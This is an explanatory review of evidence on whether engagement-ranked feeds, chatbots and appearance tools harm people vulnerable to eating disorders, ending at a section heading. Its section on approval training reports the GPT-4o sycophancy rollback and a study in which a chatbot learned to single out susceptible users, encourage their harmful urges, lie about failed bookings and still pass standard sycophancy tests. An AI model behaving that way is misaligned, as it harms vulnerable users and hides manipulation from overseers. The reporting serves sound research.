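# Engagement-driven feeds, AI chatbots and appearance tools: do they harm people vulnerable to eating disorders and poor body image?

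## Eating disorders, body image and the AI systems in question

Eating disorders are psychiatric illnesses that disturb how a person eats and, in most cases, how they feel about their own weight and shape. They tend to begin in the teens and early twenties. People of that age are also among the heaviest users of social media, where software picks much of what they see, and they can now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT about food, exercise and looks. Clinicians, parents and regulators worry that this software is harmful. Its makers tune it to hold users' attention or win their approval, and people can keep using and liking it while getting worse. Whether the worry is justified depends on several separate questions, some much better studied than others.

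### The illnesses and how common they are

Clinicians diagnose eating disorders from two manuals, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 and the American DSM-5, which mostly agree. Ridout, Young and colleagues summarise the main categories in *Eating disorders*, a chapter of England's national survey of adult mental health. People with anorexia nervosa have a significantly low body weight or marked weight loss, an intense fear of gaining weight and a distorted perception of their own body. People with bulimia nervosa binge repeatedly, try to compensate for the eating, and base their self-worth too much on shape and weight. Binge eating disorder involves binges that bring a sense of lost control and marked distress, without attempts to compensate. A residual category covers serious cases that don't meet the full criteria for any of these. People with avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder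 (ARFID) limit what they eat without any disturbance of body image, so arguments about idealised bodies on screens mostly don't apply to them.

In the 2023/4 English survey, every participant received SCOFF, a five-question screening questionnaire, and clinically trained interviewers then examined some of those who scored above its threshold. On the questionnaire, 9.1% of adults screened positive. After the examinations, an estimated 1.3% of adults, or about 600,000 people, had had an eating disorder in the past year (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 2.2%). Among 16- to 24-year-olds, 20.1% screened positive and an estimated 2.5% had had an eating disorder. The screening figures are not estimates of illness, so it would be wrong to cite this survey as showing that one in five young people had an eating disorder.

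Even the smaller figure of 1.3% is uncertain, because it rests on 26 people. The interviewers found another 13 people with an eating disorder who had scored below the SCOFF threshold, but the survey's protocol excluded them from the estimate. None of the 26 was underweight, which suggests that the survey picked up few people with anorexia. Writing for the organisation that ran the survey, Morris, Hill and colleagues (2026) accept in *Mental Health in England* that the estimate may be conservative.

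In a separate English survey of young people, more than one in ten 17- to 19-year-olds had an eating disorder in 2023, up from less than 1% six years earlier, according to The Irish News' *Eating disorder rates four times higher in girls than boys, survey shows* (2023). Ridout and colleagues report that the rate among 11- to 16-year-olds rose from 0.5% to 2.6%, based on screening items. The one-in-ten figure is hard to reconcile with the adult survey's 2.5%, even allowing for that estimate's wide margin of error (0.8% to 7.4%). Differences in method probably explain much of the gap.

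WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) estimates that 16 million people worldwide had anorexia or bulimia in 2021. That is about 0.2% of the population, but among people aged 20 to 24 it was 0.8% of women and 0.4% of men. The estimate excludes binge eating disorder and the residual category. An analysis cited by Ridout and colleagues added both to the 2019 estimate, raising it from 0.2% to 0.7%.

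Rates of anorexia and bulimia rose between 1990 and 2023, according to *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators, 2026). This rise is not clear evidence of harm from social media, because the period begins well before social media feeds existed, and Ridout and colleagues list other possible causes alongside social media, including rising obesity, the pandemic and broader diagnostic criteria.

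Solmi, Radua and colleagues (2021), in *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide*, pooled population studies and found that the onset of eating disorders peaks at 15.5 years. About 48% of cases begin before 18 and 82% before 25. The median age at onset is 17 for anorexia, 18 for bulimia and 20 for binge eating disorder.

Anorexia is among the deadliest psychiatric illnesses. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, combined 22 studies and found about five times as many deaths as expected for people of the same age and sex (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.4). Suicide accounted for 21% of the deaths and heart problems for 19%. Most of the studies came from specialist clinics, whose patients are probably sicker than average. An analysis of English primary care records, *Mortality and hospital admissions in people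 with eating disorders*, found lower ratios on a slightly different measure: 3.5 for anorexia, about 2 for eating disorders overall, and no clear excess for bulimia.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Far more people struggle with eating or body image than have a diagnosis. Disordered eating covers restriction, bingeing, purging or compulsive exercise that may not amount to an illness. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with DeJong, Michigan State University psychologist Blair Burnette cites an estimate that it affects about 20% of college students. Body dissatisfaction is a negative judgement of one's body or appearance, and *Risk and resilience in eating disorders* traces it to the gap between the body a person perceives and the body they think they should have. *The Moderating Effect of Suggestibility* cites rates of body dissatisfaction of 14% to 22% in women, 8% to 12% in men, and 24% to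 46% in adolescent girls.

Body dissatisfaction matters because it often precedes an eating disorder. *Risk factors for eating disorders* (Barakat, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes an eight-year study of adolescent girls in which body dissatisfaction, perceived pressure to be thin and acceptance of thinness as an ideal all predicted who later developed an eating disorder. Dissatisfaction is still a weak predictor, because it is so common and diagnoses are so rare that most people who dislike their bodies will not develop an eating disorder. So if a video lowers body satisfaction in an experiment, it has worsened a risk factor, but this doesn't show that it causes eating disorders.

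A vulnerable user is someone with a current or past eating disorder, or with marked body dissatisfaction. Some researchers define the group by diagnosis and others by questionnaire score, and in the English survey that choice alone changes the group's size sevenfold. No one can identify these people by looking at them. *Eating Disorders*, a leaflet from the US National Institute of Mental Health, stresses that the illnesses occur at every body weight, age and gender, and that people who appear healthy can be extremely ill.

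Boys and men are easy to overlook, partly because many of them want to be bigger rather than thinner. Muscle dysmorphia is a persistent belief that one is not muscular or lean enough, and it can lead to rigid dieting, excessive training and sometimes drug use. Diagnostic manuals classify it as a form of body dysmorphic disorder, but *Algorithm‐Defined Muscle Dysmorphia Estimates Across Weighting and Case‐Definition Strategies* notes that it overlaps substantially with eating disorders. Ganson, Mitchison and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and correlates of muscle dysmorphia*, surveyed 1,488 boys and men aged 15 to 35 in Canada and the United States and classed 2.8% as probable cases. They recruited through Instagram and Snapchat advertisements and used questionnaires without clinical interviews, so the figure is rough. *Muscle-building supplement use is associated with muscle dysmorphia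 symptomatology* cites a much higher figure based on a looser criterion, with 26% of boys and young men in a Canadian sample scoring above a screening cut-off.

Lai and colleagues found similar excess mortality in men and women with anorexia. Across all eating disorders, the excess in the English records was larger in males (4.6 times) than in females (1.9 times), possibly because doctors recognise the illness later in men. Yet *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come* (Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 articles on TikTok, eating disorders and body image and found mostly unrepresentative samples of young women. Much of what researchers believe about how feeds affect boys is therefore extrapolated from girls.

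### What the systems are for

In 2008, Facebook showed people posts from friends, family and pages they followed, newest first. The big platforms have since moved towards recommendation systems, which predict how a user will react to many items and use those predictions to choose and order what appears. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) describes the clearest case. A new TikTok user picks a few broad interests, and an endless stream of videos, averaging about 30 seconds each, starts at once.

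The app collects information about users from each video they watch. It records deliberate signals (likes, comments and follows) and passive ones (watch time, replays, pauses and swipe speed). Griffiths and colleagues describe the system's purpose as engagement, by which they mean time on the platform. Companies also measure engagement in likes, comments, replies and return visits. TikTok reports about 1.6 billion active users.

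Unlike a feed, which selects other people's posts, a chatbot writes its own answers. Developers first train a model on a large body of text. People then compare or rate its answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers and on written rules of conduct, but human approval is still an important target. Training for approval can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep users coming back, because they sell chatbots largely by subscription and people who stop using a chatbot will eventually stop paying for it.

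Appearance tools vary more. Some rate the face or body in a selfie the user uploads, often with suggestions for improvement. Others edit images, ranging from camera filters that smooth skin and reshape a jaw to apps that slim or bulk up a body in a photograph. Image generators can produce pictures of people who never existed, or of the user with a different body. The makers have no single aim, since they want downloads, subscriptions or more use of an app's camera, depending on the product. Unlike feeds and chatbots, these tools are specifically about appearance. Someone who follows football may scroll through a feed for an hour without seeing a body ideal, but a rating app is entirely about how the user measures up to one. The categories overlap, since TikTok and Instagram include filters, and anyone can give a chatbot a photograph and ask it to judge their appearance.

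### Five links in the claim of harm

"These systems harm vulnerable people" sounds like one claim. It is a chain of five, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The aim that developers set for the system changes what it shows or tells people.
2. Vulnerable users receive more of the harmful material than other users do.
3. Exposure worsens body image soon afterwards.
4. Repeated exposure starts an eating disorder, worsens one or prolongs it.
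5. A different design would reduce the harm.

Some of these could be true and others false. Suppose a feed did send extra dieting videos to people with anorexia, and the videos lowered their mood for only an hour. That would be a reason to change the feed, but it would not make the feed a cause of illness. Or suppose the videos did make people ill, but a chronological feed or a search box would have delivered just as many of them. Then ranking by engagement would not be to blame, and changing it would achieve little. Effects on onset and relapse may also differ. A feed that never made a healthy person ill might still hinder someone who is trying to recover.

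The scheme fits feeds best. A chatbot mostly answers what people ask, so vulnerable users get more harmful replies either because they ask more questions that invite them or because the chatbot slants its replies towards the worry in the question. Exposure to a rating app begins only after the user installs it.

### Selection, the rival explanation

People who already feel bad about their bodies may seek out dieting videos, ask chatbots about weight and download apps that rate their looks. If so, researchers will find more unhappy people among heavy users even if the material had no effect on them. Researchers call this selection, and also reverse causation when distress leads to exposure.

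A correlation between watching dieting videos and disliking one's body cannot by itself show that the videos cause harm, because people who already dislike their bodies may watch more of them. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers strongly dislike their bodies and that dieting videos have no effect on anyone. If 60% of the 200 watch a lot of these videos because the subject worries them, and 15% of the other 800 do, there are 120 heavy viewers from each group. A survey would then find that 120 of the 240 heavy viewers (50%) strongly dislike their bodies, compared with 80 of the 760 light viewers (11%). Heavy viewers would be nearly five times as likely to strongly dislike their bodies, even though the videos had harmed no one.

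Now suppose that chance alone decides who watches. About 11% of everyone already disliked their body, and the videos make another 95 of the 240 heavy viewers dislike theirs. The survey gives the same results as before, 120 out of 240 and 80 out of 760. A researcher can't tell from these numbers which scenario produced them, and a bigger sample would only make the same estimates more precise.

Griffiths and colleagues describe the studies linking TikTok content to symptoms as mostly cross-sectional, meaning that they measure everything at one moment. Measuring how people felt before they started watching would give better evidence of whether the content causes harm, and randomly assigning who watches would give better evidence still, but most research on TikTok does neither. The same review cites some evidence that people with existing symptoms engage more with such content. In a nine-week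 study, students with more disordered eating at the start went on to engage more with restrictive content, though the analysis could not separate changes within a person from differences between people.

Even when we know who felt bad first, a shared cause could still explain the link. In the English survey, 4.5% of adults with a common mental health condition such as anxiety or depression had an eating disorder, against 0.5% of other adults. If anxious people also spend more time on their phones, phone use and eating disorders will occur together even if neither causes the other.

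Selection and harm can also occur together. A girl who is unhappy with her body lingers on a dieting video, the app records the pause and shows her more of the same, and the next fifty videos make her unhappier. Her distress led to the exposure, which still harmed her. She never looked for the videos, because where a feed runs on passive signals such as pauses, the software does part of the selecting.

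## How optimising for attention or approval could cause harm

If feeds and chatbots do harm people with eating disorders, the harm is almost certainly a side effect of rewarding something else, such as longer visits or better ratings. A fairly detailed theory of how this could happen draws on how software learns from behaviour and how people who are unhappy with their bodies behave.

### How a feed ranks posts

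*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), an expert report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes four stages in building a feed. The platform first removes posts that break its rules. A fast, crude process then picks candidates from what remains, which can be billions of items. A slower model scores each candidate for the particular user. Finally, the platform rearranges the top of the list, for instance to stop one account from filling it.

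Most of the personalising happens at the scoring stage. The model predicts how likely the user is to react to a post in various ways, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability of the reaction)

X (2026) gives this formula in the documentation for its "For You" feed. The predicted reactions include likes, replies, reposts and pausing on a post ("dwelling"). Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to annoy the user ranks lower.

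The model estimates the probabilities from data, but the company chooses the weights. Facebook once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2020, it cut that weight to a small fraction of its former value after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news article, that X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that release, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 0.004 for each second the user is expected to spend looking. A blog is a weak source, and X may have changed the weights since, but these figures are good enough to show how the sum works.

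The predictions in this example are invented. A friend's holiday photo has a 4% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a reply and an expected 5 seconds of viewing, so it scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. A stranger's weight-loss video has a 1% chance of a like, a 0.1% chance of a reply and an expected 20 seconds of viewing, so it scores 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.08 = 0.09. The video ranks higher, although the user is only a quarter as likely to like it. X's real system predicts about sixty reactions and adjusts the total afterwards, so the example only shows that viewing time can outweigh a lower chance of a like.

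### Why lingering counts

Platforms rely on passive signals, such as viewing time, because they are abundant. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that users actively engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. But every video produces a viewing time, even if the user swipes past it immediately. By his estimate, someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. In 2016, YouTube's engineers also cited the abundance of viewing data as their reason for training on what people watched instead of on thumbs-up and survey answers.

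Moehring and colleagues class dwell time, or how long a user pauses on a post, as an ambiguous signal from which a platform has to infer a preference. A user might stop on a video of a very thin woman because she admires the woman, is alarmed, or is comparing their waists, and the system records an eight-second pause the same way in each case.

The ranking formula that Twitter (now X) published in 2023 apparently left out dwelling, or lingering on a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* argues that this was a good choice because ranking by such signals amplifies things people can't help staring at. X's 2026 code does predict dwelling.

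A platform can treat someone with an eating disorder differently without identifying her as ill. According to Narayanan, most ranking models in effect estimate how similar users reacted to similar posts, and in doing so they can reconstruct traits such as age, gender or race that weren't among their inputs. The same process could group people who pause on the same dieting and body-comparison videos, some of whom would have eating disorders.

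### A worked example of the feedback loop

In another invented example, body-focused posts make up 3% of a user's feed, and she looks at each for 1.3 times as long as at other posts. At every update, the system multiplies the odds of showing her a body-focused post by 1.3. The odds are the share of body-focused posts divided by the share of all other posts, so they start at 3/97, or about 0.031. Ten updates multiply them by 1.3^10, or about 13.8, which brings them to 0.43. Body-focused posts then make up 0.43/1.43, or about 30%, of her feed.

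| Updates | Looks 1.3 times as long | Looks 1.1 times as long | Looks equally long (1.0) | 1.3 times, with a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 30% | 7% | 3% | 10% |
| 20 | 85% | 17% | 3% | 10% |

At a ratio of 1.0, the share of body-focused posts doesn't change. Two friends could use the same app under the same rule, and that share would grow only for the one who lingers on those posts. Small differences in attention also matter a great deal. After ten updates, the share is 7% at a ratio of 1.1 and 30% at 1.3. The cap takes effect at the fifth update and stops the compounding, but it still leaves her with more than three times as many body-focused posts as she started with and doesn't correct how the system interprets her pauses.

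The model leaves out most of what happens in a real feed. Platforms use many signals besides viewing time, try out new topics and mix subjects for variety. People get bored, which would lower the ratio, or press "not interested". The ratio could also rise if seeing more bodies made the user more preoccupied with her own. A feed that is 30% body-focused posts is a problem only if the posts do some harm, which the calculation does not measure.

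Real feeds can adapt quickly. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, cite research in which TikTok amplified content matching a user's interests, often within 200 recommendations. That is a little over two days' viewing at the median they cite of about 90 videos a day.

### When impulses and considered wishes conflict

Viewing time is an unreliable guide to what people want, because they also linger on things they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

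Their user has an impulsive self and a considered self. Each post has a probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, and when it does, the user moves on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value *v* from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each post also costs *W*, the value of doing something else with the time. If the user visits at all, the expected number of posts viewed (*T*) and the expected net benefit to the considered self (*S*) are:

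*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each line, the first term covers the part of the visit that the considered self wants, and the second covers the overrun. The overrun increases *T* and reduces *S*, but the platform can only measure *T*.

When *W* is 1, *v* is 2 and *q* is 0.8, a user with no impulsive pull (*p* = 0) views five posts on average and gains 5. If the platform finds more compulsive material and *p* rises to 0.75, she views eight posts and gains 2. When *p* reaches five-sixths, she views ten and gains nothing. If *p* rises any further, her considered self foresees that she would view too many posts and decides not to visit at all. Engagement therefore rises with *p*, peaks when the user gains nothing, and then drops to zero.

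Suppose the platform had instead found posts that held her considered interest for longer, raising *q* to 0.9 with *p* still at 0. She would again view ten posts, but gain 10. The platform could not distinguish the best of these cases from the worst by the length of the visit alone.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, even a platform that wants its users to be happy goes wrong, because it mistakes what they do for what they want. Some material is both hard to put down and worth having, and for that material, engagement and benefit can rise together, up to a point.

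There is some evidence that the conflict is real, though not from research on body image. Moehring and colleagues quote a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts close to breaking Facebook's rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for them.

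The model fits eating disorders imperfectly. At worst, its user wastes time, whereas the worry about dieting videos is that their effects last. The model also assumes that what she wants on reflection is good for her. Someone with anorexia may still want to lose weight after calm reflection, and may ask for the posts that keep her ill. A feed based on her stated preferences could therefore be as bad for her as one based on which posts she pauses on.

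### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

Chatbots raise a similar problem. Training them on ratings from paid raters or users works well when people prefer good answers, but people sometimes prefer agreeable ones.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why people may give harmful answers good ratings. People like having their views confirmed. They rate an answer within seconds, while the effects of bad advice may take weeks to show, and they can't always tell what the chatbot has done or left out. A woman who writes that she hates her body and has decided to diet may well rate a warm, encouraging reply above one that questions the plan. If enough people do this, training on their ratings will favour encouragement, though no developer asked for it. It is unclear how much of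 chatbots' sycophancy comes from training on user ratings, since models may also pick it up from the text they first learn from.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the chatbot had become so agreeable that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off before the release, but OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable test results and to signs that users who tried the new version liked it.

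Everyone who used ChatGPT that week could see the problem, but Williams and colleagues studied one that would be much harder to spot. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, these users told a chatbot therapist about an urge, such as taking drugs or stealing. When every user rewarded encouragement to act on the urge, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training.

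The researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning that they would reward a harmful answer, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions usually hinted that susceptible users were gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints. An estimated 1.3% of English adults had an eating disorder in the past year, so they may be a large enough group for a model to learn to treat differently.

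Standard remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but in a ticket-booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking customers out of the trip instead.

The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can arise, but provides little evidence of how often it does. It involved no real people, and the researchers decided in advance who would reward bad answers. Llama-3-8B is also much smaller than the chatbots people use in 2026, though the team got similar overall effects with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Much commercial training relies on paid raters, and the model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn to flatter people in general but not to single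 out the susceptible ones. The risk of targeting grows when a company trains directly on ratings from users whose histories the model can read.

### What people do with what they see

Psychologists have several explanations for why seeing idealised bodies or hearing agreeable answers might affect people. Most of these explanations predate TikTok.

In 1954 Leon Festinger proposed that people judge themselves by comparing themselves with others when they have no objective standard. Looks are one such case. People usually feel worse after an upward appearance comparison, in which the other person seems better looking. A school class has a limited number of such people, but a feed can draw on the most striking faces and bodies from millions of accounts, many posed or edited, and show a new one every 30 seconds.

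People with eating disorders seem to compare their appearance on TikTok far more often than healthy users do. In a study that Griffiths and colleagues describe, the difference in self-reported frequency was 0.86 standard deviations, which would put the average person with an eating disorder above about 80% of the healthy group. Selection could account for some of that gap.

Internalisation works more slowly than comparison. People may know that magazines and influencers favour a thin or muscular body without caring whether they have one. They internalise the ideal when they adopt it as their own standard, and from then on they see an ordinary body as a failure. In the tripartite influence model, which J. Kevin Thompson and colleagues set out in 1999, pressure from family, peers and the media leads people both to compare themselves with others and to internalise ideals. This lowers their satisfaction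 with their bodies, which in turn encourages disordered eating.

Body checking, which means repeatedly inspecting or measuring one's body or parts of it, may help keep an eating disorder going once it has begun. In cognitive behavioural accounts, checking keeps attention on supposed flaws, which then seem larger and lead to more checking. A video that invites viewers to examine a particular body part could prompt body checking, and so could an app that scores selfies.

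Reassurance seeking is a similar habit that involves other people. A man asks whether he looks fat, hears that he doesn't, feels better for an hour and asks again. Friends eventually get tired of this or suggest he get help. A chatbot will keep answering however many times he asks, and the comforting answer is the one he is most likely to rate highly. Each reply could be kind and accurate and still reinforce the habit, so the problem is hard to catch by checking replies one at a time.

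These accounts predict different things. If comparison causes the harm, people should feel worse within minutes of seeing the material, which experiments can easily test. Internalisation should build up over months, so a short experiment would mostly miss it. Checking and reassurance seeking should matter most for people who are already unwell, and might not affect the number of new cases.

### Why a company might want to avoid this

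A serious objection to the whole theory is that companies make money from people who stay for years, and someone whose feed makes her miserable may delete the app. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform that relies too heavily on compulsive material loses the user entirely. Moehring and colleagues list retention and time spent as TikTok's two key metrics, so the company has a direct reason to care whether people come back.

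Companies sometimes act on this. X subtracts points from posts that a user seems likely to block or report. In a year-long test, Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but eventually lowered it, Narayanan reports. If all harm led users to block or report posts or to use the platform less, commercial incentives might be enough to protect them.

Much of the harm probably doesn't show up in companies' tests. Narayanan points out that companies are good at measuring whether a change brings people back the next day, but few tests run long enough to detect regret that takes six months to set in. Companies also don't always choose the less harmful option when they know of one. In 2021 Facebook built a model to demote posts that users judged "bad for the world". The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one.

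Vulnerable users are also too few to affect an average much. Suppose a change to a feed raises viewing time by 1% for most users but drives away a tenth of the 2% who are vulnerable. Total viewing still rises by about 0.8%, so a test of the change counts as a success. Distressed users may not leave at all. In the data Griffiths and colleagues describe, people with eating disorders found it harder than others to stop using TikTok but spent about the same amount of time on it, so a company looking only at usage would have seen nothing unusual about them.

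The GPT-4o episode partly supports the objection, because OpenAI reversed course within days. But millions of people could see that fault. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model that had learned to mislead 2% of its users, and it scored no worse than the original model.

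## What feeds show to vulnerable users

If the theory is right, a feed that learns from attention should send more dieting and body-focused posts to people who find them hard to scroll past. Outside researchers can check this by asking real users for copies of their records, or by running test accounts that imitate users and noting which posts appear. Records show what people with eating disorders actually receive, but not why. Test accounts are better for finding out why, because the researcher controls everything the account does, but no one with an eating disorder is using them.

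### TikTok records donated by patients

Some TikTok users download a list of the videos they have watched and give it to researchers, which is called data donation. In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) analysed a month of viewing by 42 people with eating disorders, 76% of whom had anorexia, and 49 healthy people. They searched the 1.03 million videos for four kinds: appearance, dieting, exercise and "toxic" eating disorder videos, the last being much the same as pro-eating-disorder content.

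The people with eating disorders received more of all four kinds of video than the healthy group. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, a newsletter article by a former director of group therapy at an eating disorders programme, quotes the increases from the paper's abstract: 146% for appearance videos, 142% for exercise, 335% for dieting and 4,343% (about 44 times as many) for toxic videos.

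Percentages this large are easy to misread. In an interview published by Michigan State University (2026), the last figure was given as "over 4,000 times more", which is about 90 times too high. The interview also includes the claim that people receive these videos whether or not they engage with them in any way, but the researchers' finding was narrower and concerned likes.

In their later review, Griffiths and colleagues describe that result for dieting videos. People with eating disorders were slightly more likely than healthy people to actively engage with them, but much more likely to be shown them. The two groups used TikTok about equally, so heavier use can't explain the gap in what they were shown, and the small difference in how often they liked the videos probably can't either. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that TikTok was responding to passive signals such as watch time.

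That is plausible, but the records don't rule out other explanations. Likes are a weak measure of interest, since people like so few of the videos they watch, and someone hiding an illness may avoid liking anything related to it. Users can also search for videos and follow accounts. A month is also a short period, and a woman who searched for dieting videos at 16 could still be getting them at 19 without having liked one since. In all of these cases, the user's own behaviour shaped her feed, though not always in a way she would recognise or still want.

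The review also covers work by Dondzilo and colleagues, who found that engaging with appearance-related videos predicted receiving more of them. This is the feedback loop the theory describes, at least over the period they measured.

### How much of the feed is affected

A figure 44 times higher than another can still be very low, so absolute figures are also needed. The best ones come from a second paper by the Melbourne team, *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026). The team counted two kinds of video in a month of TikTok records from 42 people who reported a clinical diagnosis of an eating disorder. They identified the videos by their hashtags, using software that also detects the deliberate misspellings people use to get past moderators.

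| Videos received in one month | Average | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All videos | 5,871 | 4,202 | 16,911 |
| Recovery videos | 139 | 67 | 750 |
| Pro-eating-disorder videos | 39 | 13.5 | 157 |
| Recovery videos, share of feed | 3.3% | 2.0% | 15.8% |
| Pro-eating-disorder videos, share of feed | 1.2% | 0.3% | 20.2% |

At the median, patients watched about 140 videos a day and received a pro-eating-disorder video roughly every other day. Some received none. The average share of pro-eating-disorder videos was 1.2%, four times the median, because the share was far higher for a few people than for the rest. For one person, it was a fifth of the feed. Nobody received more than 157 such videos, so this person watched at most about 780 videos all month, which is light use for this group. Leaving this person out would cut the average share to about 0.7%.

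If the 44-fold ratio from the 2024 study applied here, healthy users would average about one pro-eating-disorder video a month, compared with 39 for patients. This estimate is rough because the researchers improved their method of finding the videos between the two papers.

The counts are probably too low. A search by hashtag misses videos with no tag, or with a code word the researchers don't know. The researchers also excluded videos that carried both recovery and pro-eating-disorder hashtags, about a quarter of those they identified. Including these would probably more than double the number of videos with a pro-eating-disorder tag. Some videos will also have been wrongly counted as pro-eating-disorder, since a hashtag is a poor guide to what a video contains.

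The dieting figure could matter more than the better-known 4,343% figure for pro-eating-disorder videos. If dieting videos made up 2% of a healthy user's feed, they would make up nearly 9% of a patient's feed at 4.35 times that rate. The patient would see almost 400 extra dieting videos in a month of average use, compared with fewer than 40 extra pro-eating-disorder videos. Each dieting video is presumably milder, and many would look unremarkable to a moderator or a parent, but there would be ten times as many extra ones. The 2% is invented, so this calculation only illustrates why ratios are a poor way to rank these categories by importance.

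### Are the two samples the same people?

The 2024 and 2026 papers may not be independent evidence, because they may share a sample. Each covers 42 patients, about 76% of them with anorexia, and uses one month of TikTok data. The University of Melbourne's *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders* describes a project with similar data, and two of the data specialists it lists later co-wrote the 2026 paper. Griffiths and colleagues don't state whether they reused the earlier sample.

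The number of videos suggests otherwise. The 2024 total is about 11,300 videos per person, nearly double the 2026 average. If the 42 patients and their records were the same in both papers, the 49 healthy people must have averaged about 16,000 videos each, which is hard to reconcile with equal use by the two groups. The people may have been different, or they may have been the same and the later analysis lost many of their videos, for instance because TikTok or the creators had since deleted them. Because it is unclear whether the people were the same, it would be unwise to count the 2026 paper as a replication.

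The two papers also differ in their findings on symptoms. In 2024, the researchers found that people whose feeds leaned more heavily towards the four kinds of video had more severe symptoms. In 2026, they found almost no relationship, with correlations between symptoms and the numbers or shares of recovery and pro-eating-disorder videos all between −0.08 and 0.08. One possible reason is that the 2024 analysis may have pooled patients and healthy people. That would produce a link almost automatically, because the healthy people had fewer symptoms and fewer such videos. Among patients alone, a link would have to come from differences in how ill they were. The 2026 sample was also too small to rule out a correlation of up to about 0.3 in either direction.

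Both samples provide evidence mostly about young women with anorexia who were willing to share their data. The 2026 participants came from psychology courses and eating disorder support organisations, and people in touch with a support organisation may well see more recovery videos than other patients. None of the 42 identified as male.

### Recovery videos that reinforce the illness

Recovery videos were more than three times as common as pro-eating-disorder videos in the 2026 records, but the two are not easy to tell apart. In another part of the same paper, Griffiths and colleagues analysed the top 25 search results for each of ten popular recovery hashtags, 250 posts in all, collected in June 2025 without logging in to an account. Half contained something that reinforced disordered eating, such as before-and-after body comparisons, displays of measured food, or romanticised starvation.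 Recovery-oriented material appeared in 58% and ambiguous material in 28%. Many posts fit more than one category, so the same post could encourage recovery and also reinforce disordered eating.

The 50% figure is less reliable than it looks because one researcher led the coding, using a method intended for interpreting themes, not for measuring how common they are. Another team might arrive at a different figure. However, the paper cites a similar result from an earlier study by Greene and colleagues, in which 44% of 241 recovery videos contained elements of diet culture, such as restrictive food rules or presenting recovery as weight loss.

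Patients with more recovery videos in their feeds also tended to have more pro-eating-disorder videos. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that ranking the patients by either number gave the same order. Some of this correlation reflects how much each patient used TikTok, but it was still 0.81 after the researchers adjusted for the total number of videos.

The correlation doesn't show that watching recovery videos leads to watching harmful ones, because it compares patients with one another over a whole month and the researchers did not look at which kind of video came first. Someone preoccupied with her illness might linger on both. A recommendation system that predicts interest is also unlikely to distinguish between videos about recovering from an illness and videos about staying ill if the same people watch both. Creators may make the two kinds harder to tell apart by adding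 both sorts of hashtag to reach a larger audience.

Evidence from Pinterest is somewhat more direct. Griffiths and colleagues cite work by Golbeck in which viewing recovery posts led the platform to recommend posts that reinforced eating disorders. TikTok users interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* (Parnell, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) gave similar accounts. Some eating disorder organisations advise people in recovery to follow recovery accounts, and someone who takes only that part of the advice could be shown more of the content she was trying to avoid.

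### Meta's own study of teenagers on Instagram

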